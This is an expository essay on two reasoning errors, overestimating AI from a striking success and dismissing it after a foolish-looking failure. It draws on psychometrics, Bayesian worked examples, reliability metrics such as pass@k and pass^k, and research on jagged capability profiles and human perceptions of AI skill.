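# Reasoning errors in judging AI from its best and worst performances

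## The two errors and the terms needed to discuss them

People usually judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system from a few of its performances, often ones striking enough to share. Two opposite reasoning errors are common in these judgments. *Overestimation from a success* is inferring broad competence from an impressive performance that does not support it. *Dismissal from a failure* is denying a real capability because the system made a mistake that looks foolish to people.

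*How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, in The Indian Express, describes two cases, each of which can lead to one of the errors. In the summer of 2025, systems built by Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's top high-school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. The Olympiad result can lead people to conclude that a machine so good at mathematics could do an accountant's job, or at least give sound advice about an errand. From the repair-shop answer, they might conclude that the machine understands nothing, so its mathematics must be recitation or a trick.

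These conclusions share the premise that anyone who can do the hard thing can do the easy thing. People who accept it will expect a machine that does the hard thing to manage the easy one, and will doubt that a machine that botches the easy thing can do the hard one. The premise works fairly well for people. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that in the human brain many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Whether the premise holds for a given machine is a factual question that experience with clever people does not answer.

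### Language models, benchmarks and varying answers

The chatbots that Weeraman tried are language models that have been trained further. A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through layers of adjustable numbers. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the basic training. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the numbers to make the missing word more probable, and the process repeats over vast amounts of text. Afterwards, developers train the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions, write code and work through hard problems, partly with feedback from human workers.

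To produce an answer, the software around the model picks one word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. In most chatbots, the pick is partly random. Suppose the model gives "drive" a probability of 70 percent and "walk" 30 percent at the decisive point in the repair-shop answer. If ten people asked the identical question, about three would get the bad advice to walk, and each of the ten would see only one performance. *Reliability* is how often a system succeeds when the same task is repeated, and one answer is very little evidence of it.

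Wording also matters, because changing the words in a question changes all the probabilities that follow. Researchers at Apple took simple arithmetic problems from a widely used test and added irrelevant details. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 190 regardless of their size. According to The Yale Review, all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such variations than on the originals.

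A *benchmark* is a test made up of items that together should measure some capability. GSM8K has more than eight thousand grade-school word problems; FrontierMath has hundreds of problems, from undergraduate to research level. A benchmark score pools many performances, so it is better evidence than an anecdote, but people can still infer too much from it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, complained in a keynote that the public tends to read rising scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's job (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). This is his impression, and he offered no survey to support it.

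### Jagged profiles

A *jagged capability profile* is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that does not match what people find hard and easy. Karpathy coined the related term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Jaggedness is always relative to a standard, which here is the human one. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that humans are also jagged relative to each other.

Uneven abilities don't have to mislead anyone. A pocket calculator adds faster than any accountant but can't do any other office work, and this misleads no one because everyone knows what a calculator is for. The economist Joshua Gans says in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* that all technologies are good at some things and bad at others, but with AI "we don't know which is which." Because people don't know what AI can do, they judge it by what they know about human abilities.

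### Performance and competence

*Performance* is what a system did on a particular occasion. *Competence* is what it can do under suitable conditions. A system may perform above its competence, getting a problem right by luck or because the problem and its solution were in the training text. It may also perform below it, getting a problem wrong that it would solve with a clearer question or more time.

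In the opening example, Google and OpenAI entered experimental versions of their models in the Olympiad and gave them hours of working time, while Weeraman typed a short question into public chatbots. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, settings and computing time used to draw out what a system can do, and it differed greatly between the two cases. Some of the contrast in performance therefore comes from the conditions. How much is unknown, because nobody in the example gave the repair-shop question to the Olympiad systems.

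### Earlier statements of the errors

Warnings against overestimation are nearly as old as the field. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attributed the optimism of the day to the early success of programs that showed simple forms of intelligent behavior and to a belief that intelligent activities differ only in their degree of complexity. Anyone who holds that belief will count each working program, however small, as progress toward human intelligence. Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy," a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

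Dreyfus went further than the warning, concluding from the difficulties programmers had met by 1965 that two of four types of intelligent activity were out of reach for the digital computer. Progress there, he wrote, would have to await machines "of an entirely different sort," with the human brain as the only existing prototype. He thought tolerance of ambiguity was one of the missing human capacities. Chatbots running on digital computers now cope with a good deal of ambiguity, though they work quite differently from the hand-written programs he was attacking. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, was scornful at the time. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) singled out an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it. Dreyfus had good reason to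 distrust extrapolation from small successes, but much weaker reason to treat the obstacles of 1965 as permanent.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, described the inference from success in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He wrote that when people hear a system has performed some task, they think of the general competence a person performing it would have and assume the system has it too. His "competence" is a little broader than the sense given above because it includes the related abilities that come with a skill in people. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives the example of a program of the time that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows how a baby is put together and where in the picture it is. The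 program could be fooled by a collage of baby parts and was useless for guiding a robot to pick the baby up.

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later made the point the first of his three "laws," with language models as his example of an overestimated technology. He also asserts that such models "cannot reason at all," on the ground that they are not doing what humans do when they reason. This is a claim about process, so it is not quite dismissal from a failure, but it can lead a reader to the same conclusion. Brooks objects to the word "reasoning" because it leads to bad predictions of how well the technology will work. His flat denial has the same drawback, since a reader who accepted it would probably not have expected a model to solve five Olympiad problems.

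The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, set out four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. The first is Dreyfus's: that narrow successes lie on a continuum with general intelligence. The second comes closest to the shared premise of the two errors, since it is the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines and what is hard for people is hard for machines. Another concerns names. Researchers call a test the "General Language Understanding Evaluation," a program beats the human average on it, and headlines announce that a machine understands language better than people do, although the test covers only a limited version of the ability in its title. (The remaining fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, bears less on the present subject.)

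Parts of Mitchell's chapter have dated. She listed carrying on a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her argument does not depend on that item, but it shows the risk of replacing the human scale of difficulty with another fixed list. She also wrote that the "non-humanlike errors" of neural networks made it clear that they do not understand their data, "at least not in the human sense." That qualification matters because a bizarre mistake is fairly good evidence that a machine works differently from a person, but much weaker evidence that it cannot do the task.

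### What makes the inference an error

Both errors draw a conclusion that the evidence does not support, and later events do not change that. An observer in 2014 who saw the program's caption for Brooks's photograph and concluded that the program could guide a robot's arms would have had no grounds, since a caption contains nothing about where a hand should go. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 could control physical robots even on tasks for which it had no explicit training, a claim that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Even if the claim holds up and machines can now both caption photographs and control robots, the 2014 inference was still a bad one. Likewise, a person who saw the repair-shop answer and declared that chatbots would never contribute to mathematical research would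 have had no grounds, even if progress had stopped the next day.

Some conclusions do follow from a single performance. One correct proof settles a mathematical question, however many wrong attempts came before it, and one disastrous answer shows that disastrous answers can occur. Coey argues that best-case performance matters more where one success is enough and checking is easy, as in the search for a proof or a new material, and that worst-case performance matters more where one failure can do irreversible harm. The errors arise when people generalize from one performance to other tasks or occasions. How far they can generalize depends on how much success in one case raises the probability of success in another.

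Looking only at peaks or only at failures also distorts the view of progress. In Coey's account, people who judge by the best case see rapid improvement because the peak keeps rising. People who judge by the worst case see little, because every model up to May 2026, when he was writing, still made basic mistakes somewhere. He thinks judging by the worst case is less cautious than it sounds. If a profile is very jagged, the average skill will be far above the human level by the time the weakest skill reaches it, and anyone who waited for the weakest skill will have noticed the progress late.

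Failures still deserve heavy weight when a job cannot be split into parts. Coey models a job as a chain of tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose each task's quality is its chance of success, and an AI system completes nine of a job's ten tasks with probability 0.99 each and the tenth with probability 0.3. The whole job then succeeds about 27 percent of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.3). If a person who succeeds with probability 0.95 takes over the weak task, the figure rises to about 87 percent. The same mistake can therefore ruin a system's usefulness or barely affect it, depending on whether somebody knows which task is weak and can take it over.

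### The contrast in late 2026

Both halves of the opening example are now dated. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tests new models and writes about them in a newsletter, One Useful Thing. In September, in *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) wrote that an AI had apparently solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and he noted the controversy that came with it. In a November post in the newsletter, he wrote that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations." Hallucinations are confident false statements. He had used Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer.

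The weaknesses Mollick describes differ in kind from the repair-shop answer. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He and other AI systems found no major factual errors in the result. But the first version was "accurate and joyless," the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model noticed none of them itself. Mollick also had it do original research on what happens to company registrations when governments change the filing fee. He judged the draft better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but unpublishable as it stood, because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing, leaving a paper of 182 pages.

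This is one experienced user's report on showpieces he chose himself. It does not count failures on ordinary questions, so it cannot establish that simple errors have become rare. One lapse on his list looks like a simpler error than a fault of taste. He had told the model to preregister the study, which means putting its hypothesis and methods on record beforehand, but the model kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results. Many readers cannot check such a report. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but said he could not afford to test the model on any of it and was relying on Mollick's honesty.

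Mollick has some support from a less friendly source. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* grants that models can now count the letters in a word and no longer recommend glue on pizza, but it sees a gap as wide as in 2022 on tasks with no checkable answer, such as good writing. If the weaknesses have moved to those tasks, fewer people will see a mistake foolish enough to make them dismiss AI, and overestimation will be harder to correct. Seeing what is wrong with a confident reading of a poem takes some knowledge of Auden's criticism, while anyone can see what is wrong with walking to the repair shop.

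## When one performance is evidence about others

Examiners often use a few answers to infer how a person would do on questions they didn't ask. The theory behind standardized tests explains why this usually works for people, and it also gives a way to calculate how wrong the same inference can be for a machine.

### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, present a simple version of the theory, which they call the ability model. Within a subject such as mathematics, each test-taker has a single level of ability and each item a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They measure *human difficulty* as the share of people who get an item wrong.

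The model also assumes the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the item is harder, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the item is easier. Almost everyone can add 7 and 5, so a right answer barely distinguishes a mathematician from anyone else, but a wrong answer is a bad sign. Most capable people would fail an Olympiad problem, so a failure there means little and a correct solution is impressive. Test designers score exams with formulas that have these properties, using a branch of statistics called item response theory.

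One answer can change a belief substantially. Suppose an observer thinks a test-taker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong test-takers pass an easy item 99 percent of the time and weak ones 80 percent. On a hard item, the rates are 60 and 10 percent. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the test-taker is strong as the chance that a strong test-taker gives that answer, divided by the sum of the chances for a strong and a weak one. Strong test-takers fail the easy item 1 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent, so a failure lowers the probability from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 20), or about 5 percent. A success on the hard item instead raises it from 50 percent to 60/(60 + 10), or about 86 percent.

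Now suppose the test-taker is a machine whose chance of passing an item doesn't depend on how hard the item is for humans. A strong machine passes 80 percent of items of every kind, and a weak one passes 60 percent. The same failure now lowers the probability that the machine is strong to 33 percent, and the same success raises it to only 57 percent.

| What the observer sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief in "strong" afterwards |
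|---|---|---|---|
| *Success depends on human difficulty* | | | |
| Fails an easy item | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Passes an easy item | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Fails a hard item | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Passes a hard item | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| *Success ignores human difficulty* | | | |
| Fails any item | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Passes any item | 80% | 60% | 57% |

An observer who applies the human figures to this machine will make both errors. After the easy failure, the observer will be nearly certain that the machine is weak, though the odds are only two to one. After the hard success, they will be fairly confident that it is strong, though the odds are only slightly better than even.

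Predictions about other tasks go wrong too. Before seeing any answers, the observer expects a human test-taker to pass a hard item 35 percent of the time, the average of 60 and 10. One failure on an easy item lowers that expectation to about 12 percent. For the machine, the same failure lowers it only from 70 percent to 67, so failing an easy item is almost no reason to expect the machine to fail a hard one.

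Real systems may match neither set of figures. Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT's results on school mathematics in 2023 were unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans, but they do not claim this holds for AI in general. The machine in the example is also simpler than a real one because it still has a single level of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux note that a consistent ranking may not exist if different systems excel at different tasks.

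*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) suggests that performance in one line of business gives a rough ranking of models in others, with large exceptions. It tested AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on 507 simulated office tasks such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were almost level on retail tasks, at about 69 and 68 percent, but on car insurance Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30 percent. The ranking held between models that were far apart. For example, Claude Opus 5 beat Mistral-Large-3 by at least 40 percentage points in all five lines of business.

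### Successes without competence

So far the example has treated a right answer as the result of ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give two familiar exceptions. Students can succeed without competence by cheating, and competent students can fail because they panic.

For a language model, the closest equivalent to cheating is having seen the answer in training. Suppose there is an even chance that the hard item and its solution were in the training text, and that any model trained on them passes. If the human figures apply to models that weren't, a strong model passes 80 percent of the time and a weak one 55 percent. A success then raises the probability that the model is strong to 59 percent instead of 86.

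In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which summarizes a keynote from late 2025, Melanie Mitchell warns that even when a question's exact text was not in the training data, a model can construct an answer from similar questions and answers, or use a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the right answer. Mitchell's *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs. One of its important cues was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

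Her model for catching such cases is the investigation of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof. An official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Giving him more problems under the same conditions would never have exposed this, because the cue was always present.

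Mitchell's group did something similar with a puzzle test, ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group asked people and three leading models to state the rule as well as produce the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the models. The models' other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without capturing the idea behind the puzzle. The models received the colors as numbers, and some of their rules relied on properties of those numbers that a person looking at the colors couldn't use. As Mitchell acknowledges, a stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though the models' rules almost always matched their grids. If the rules are a fair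 guide, the test score overstated how often the models had grasped the intended idea.

### Failures without incompetence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long dealt with the opposite problem, in which a failure hides an ability. Firestone (2020) borrows their methods in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when psychologists show them an object floating in midair, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

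Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone wants researchers to treat machines in the same way. They can give a machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or choose a different version of the task for each. His cases come from image recognition, and in each of them a difference that looked deep shrank or disappeared:

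- Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a program take a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and they fooled people too if the picture appeared only briefly.
- Programs confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
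- People recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph down to a certain size and then suddenly fail, while programs seemed to get worse gradually. Researchers had picked the patches to suit people. With patches that suited the programs, the programs showed the sudden drop as well.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the argument to language models. They say that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to discount the models' successes rather than their failures. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the bias of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, which ignores auxiliary causes unrelated to that ability.

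One such cause is an extra demand in the test. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or check which one the model finds more probable. The second method often gives better results because it doesn't require the model to judge sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a case from false-belief tests, which check whether someone can follow another person's false belief. A model without conversational training may give the right ending a higher probability even if it can't answer in the required format.

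Another cause is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run more or fewer internal steps before it answers. Told that someone making lamps had to buy larger jars, it had to say whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It preferred "jars" after a few steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks," after more steps, with nothing else changed. Competing processes inside a network can also cause errors. Small networks that have learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic may still give wrong answers for a while because answers they memorized earlier interfere.

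Testing people and models under different conditions can create a false contrast between them. In one experiment, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were tested without any preparation. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

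A related bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to deny that a machine has a competence because its method differs from the human one. Brooks comes close to this in claiming that language models cannot reason because they are not doing what people do. Millière and Rathkopf would ask instead how general the method is. A program with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, but one that looks up sums in a huge table cannot, since it fails on any sum outside the table.

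### Limits of the excuse

A defender can blame almost any failure on the test conditions, so that excuse needs limits. Firestone describes a case where it is weak. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. There were only two possible labels, the images were plain, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. All nine networks performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network still performed at chance after a million. Firestone concluded that networks of this design lacked the ability, though he allowed that a more accommodating test might someday find it. His conclusion does not extend to later image models with different designs.

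*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a general rule that a person may still credit a model with an ability after a failure if something else explains the failure better than a lack of that ability. Such an explanation can usually be tested, and it deserves little weight if it can't be. If an obstacle caused the failure, performance should improve when researchers remove it, as it did with the nested sentences.

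People may also disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" and then repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who had earlier found that ability in GPT-3 replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the alphabet, which models of the time did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. But a person who solves the shuffled puzzle also has to keep track of positions, so one could equally call counting part of the task. The experiment alone cannot settle what "reasoning by analogy" should include.

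*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues against applying the distinction to current models, at least in the form it takes for people. People stumble over heavily nested sentences because their working memory is limited. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles such sentences. This may be right about grammar, but it is a poor guide to other tasks. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when researchers let it write more intermediate reasoning before answering.

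*Line Goes Up?* (2025) takes a harsher view, arguing that questions designed to trip models up, together with studies of their internal workings, provide strong evidence that models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. The strength of the evidence from a trick question depends on the trick. If a model fails an arithmetic problem because of an added remark that some kiwis were smaller than average, it probably has a fragile grasp of such problems, since the remark doesn't require any new skill. The failure is weaker evidence of a fragile grasp if the change also requires counting or careful formatting.

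Human performance needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of researchers who disregard people's grammatical slips as performance errors but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with the same competence. They should treat slips by people and models the same way, whether they excuse them or count them.

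None of this helps a user whose work includes the obstacle. If a program misreads scanned invoices, an accountant whose invoices are all scanned will get errors whether or not the program could handle clean ones. A researcher asking what the program can do in principle may discount those errors. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar point about an older language model, whose failures on some sets of questions matter much more to someone testing its general understanding of language than to someone with a narrower question.

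### One try and many tries

The same system can also succeed and fail at the same task on different tries. Researchers measure this with two quantities. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a job such as writing code, where automatic tests can pick out a working version, while pass^k is better for a job such as changing airline bookings, where every customer needs a correct result.

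If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For a system that succeeds 70 percent of the time, pass@8 is 99.99 percent and pass^8 is 5.8 percent. An advertiser could truthfully say that the system almost always finds the answer within eight tries, and a critic that it rarely gets all eight right.

Researchers estimate both quantities by running the task n times and counting the successes, c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas:

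pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 14 successes in 20 runs, there are 190 pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in 91 of them and both failed in 15, so pass^2 is about 48 percent and pass@2 is about 92 percent. The formulas assume that one run doesn't affect the next. If the first run cancels a booking, the second is no longer an attempt at the same task.

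A success rate averaged over many tasks is harder to interpret. Suppose two systems both average 70 percent on ten tasks. One might always solve seven and never solve the other three, while the other solves each task 70 percent of the time. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first system, but the second might fail at any of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish such systems with a score that averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.16. The researchers applied twelve measures, including this one, to 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

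Real agents fall between these extremes. In tests by Li and colleagues, who ran each task 20 times, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of tries. If that had been its chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on any one of them would have been about 0.03 percent. It completed 47.5 percent of the tasks, about 241 of the 507, on all 20 tries. All its failures were on the remaining tasks, where it succeeded on about 36 percent of tries on average. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4 percent of tries, only nine points fewer, but completed just 17.6 percent of the tasks every time.

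A single performance can be good evidence about a repetition of the same task, even when it is poor evidence about a different one. Suppose each task's success rate over the 20 runs is its true rate, and an observer sees Claude Opus 5 attempt one of the tasks at random. Before the attempt, the expected success rate is 66.5 percent. After one success, the expected rate for that task rises to at least 82 percent, because most successes come from tasks that the model always completes. After one failure, it falls to at most 36 percent.

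### Selected successes and failures

The calculations so far assume that nobody picked the performance for its result. But a company preparing a demonstration can run a task many times and show the best attempt, and people who share chatbot mistakes online post the strangest answers.

Selection weakens the evidence about the two test-takers from the beginning. The weak one passes the hard item 10 percent of the time, so an unselected success raised the belief in "strong" from 50 percent to 86. If each gets 20 tries and only the best is shown, the weak one's best try will be a pass 88 percent of the time and the strong one's almost always, so a success raises the belief only to 53 percent. Selecting failures weakens the evidence even more. If a thousand people try the easy item and someone posts a failure, the belief hardly moves, because even a strong system that fails 1 percent of the time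 is almost certain to fail at least once in a thousand tries.

Popular chatbots receive far more than a thousand questions. Suppose one answers a billion questions a day and gives a foolish answer to one in a million. It will give a thousand foolish answers a day, and if users post one in a hundred of these, ten new screenshots will appear every day. A chatbot that gave a foolish answer to one question in a hundred would give ten million a day. A reader who sees a few screenshots a week could not tell which of the two chatbots they came from.

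Readers can learn more by asking the same model the question from the screenshot several times. Ten good answers in a row would make it unlikely that the model fails on that question more than about a quarter of the time, since a model that failed 26 percent of the time would give ten good answers in a row only about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 good answers in a row.

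## The belief that skills come bundled

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern across many mental tests in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlations, and arrived at a single one. He called it the general factor, or *g*, and believed it drew on a kind of "mental energy," though he had trouble saying exactly what it measured. A century later, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) described wide agreement that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Specific abilities still matter, since taking them into account improves long-term forecasts.

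### How much one skill reveals about another

Spearman's idea extends the ability model from one subject to many. Suppose a mathematics test and a writing test each have a correlation of 0.7 with *g* and have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Someone two standard deviations above average in mathematics, which is about the top 2 percent, will on average be about one standard deviation above average in writing, or roughly in the top sixth. If scores follow a bell curve, this person has about an 87 percent chance of being an above-average writer, but only about a 12 percent chance of standing out as much in writing as in mathematics. So even among people, a single brilliant performance is good evidence of competence in other subjects but poor evidence that the person is brilliant in them too.

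These correlations only partly explain why the belief works for people. A correlation measures how differences between people on one test go with differences on another, so it cannot pick up skills that everyone has. Almost any adult can recognize a friend's face, or see that a car has to be at the repair shop before anyone can repair it. When an observer assumes that an Olympiad medalist can manage an errand, nearly all of the confidence comes from knowing that the medalist is a person. The observer has no such basis for confidence in a machine that solves the same problems.

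The everyday idea of intelligence is broader than what intelligence tests measure. According to *On Human Intelligence*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg and colleagues found in 1981 that Americans' ideas of intelligence had three factors: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Someone with this idea who hears that a machine is intelligent may expect it to have common sense and tact as well as a good test score. The bundle varies between cultures, however. A 1994 study of Chinese views found nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory instead, and Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, note that some cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed. These findings concern ideas about people, so they suggest what someone might expect of an "intelligent" machine, but only experiments with machines can show whether people do expect it.

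People also see more bundling than there is. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a person affects the judgment of each separate trait. Army officers had rated their subordinates on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings were more strongly correlated than Thorndike thought the traits themselves could be. A bad impression can lower the ratings in the same way. Someone who watches a clever colleague do well at several things can't easily tell how much of the pattern is a halo effect and how much is the real correlation that Spearman found in test scores. People are therefore likely to overestimate how strongly human skills are correlated, though they are right that the correlation exists.

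### One scale for animals, people and machines

In debates about AI, the belief often takes the form of a single scale of intelligence, with animals near the bottom, people higher up and superhuman machines above them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) find it in some of the best-known writing on the future of AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 of "narrow" AI programs becoming steadily less narrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the most advanced AI was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability," and described how it might match one person and later all of humanity combined.

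Each of these writers used the scale as a convenient way to illustrate a particular forecast. But a reader who takes the scale literally will treat any striking performance as a measure of the machine's position on it, and may then overestimate the machine or dismiss it.

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to these graphs with an example. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. The author couldn't imagine any upbringing that would give a human that combination of skills. One commenter tried the same request on OpenAI's o3, which got it right. This was a single try, but it shows why the argument shouldn't rest on one particular mistake. The author replied that the sharp edges in what models can do were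 the surprising part, and that the word count was only an illustration.

### What people expect of an AI partner

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people expect a machine that is good at one skill to be good at others. In January 2023 they recruited 203 online workers in the United States. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, the workers estimated how many questions they had got right and how many a partner had. Half had a human partner and half had an "AI system." Two-thirds of the workers then saw both real scores, while the rest never did.

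The human partners were the five best and five worst performers from an earlier trial with 34 people. To keep real differences in skill from affecting the results, the researchers chose language models that matched these people topic by topic. For example, the strong human partners averaged 75 percent on art and 90 percent on mathematics, compared with 77 and 90 percent for the strong AI partner. The weak human partners averaged 30 and 60 percent, compared with 29 and 63 percent for the weak AI partner.

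Workers who received no feedback rated the AI an average of 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, and another person only 0.8 points above. Feedback brought the estimates closer to the truth, mostly within the first four to six sets. After 16 sets, workers still rated the strong AI about 0.6 points above an equally strong person, and the weak AI about 0.2 points above an equally weak one.

To find out how the workers thought the partner's skills were related, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the estimates of those who had seen the scores. The model estimated the partner's perceived ability in each topic and how strongly these abilities correlated. The perceived correlations were significantly higher for the AI than for a human partner, although the true correlations were similar. For example, the workers at first overestimated the weak AI overall but underestimated it in mathematics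 and video games. After the first round of scores, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including the two in which they should have raised them.

The workers did learn some of their partners' separate strengths, however. For both AI and human partners, a version of the statistical model with four abilities predicted the workers' later estimates better than a version with one. On the researchers' measure of fit, where zero would be perfect prediction, the score improved from −1.82 to −1.72 for the AI and from −1.81 to −1.74 for human partners. But the workers expected the AI's abilities to be more even than a person's, and by the last round their estimates still differed too little from topic to topic.

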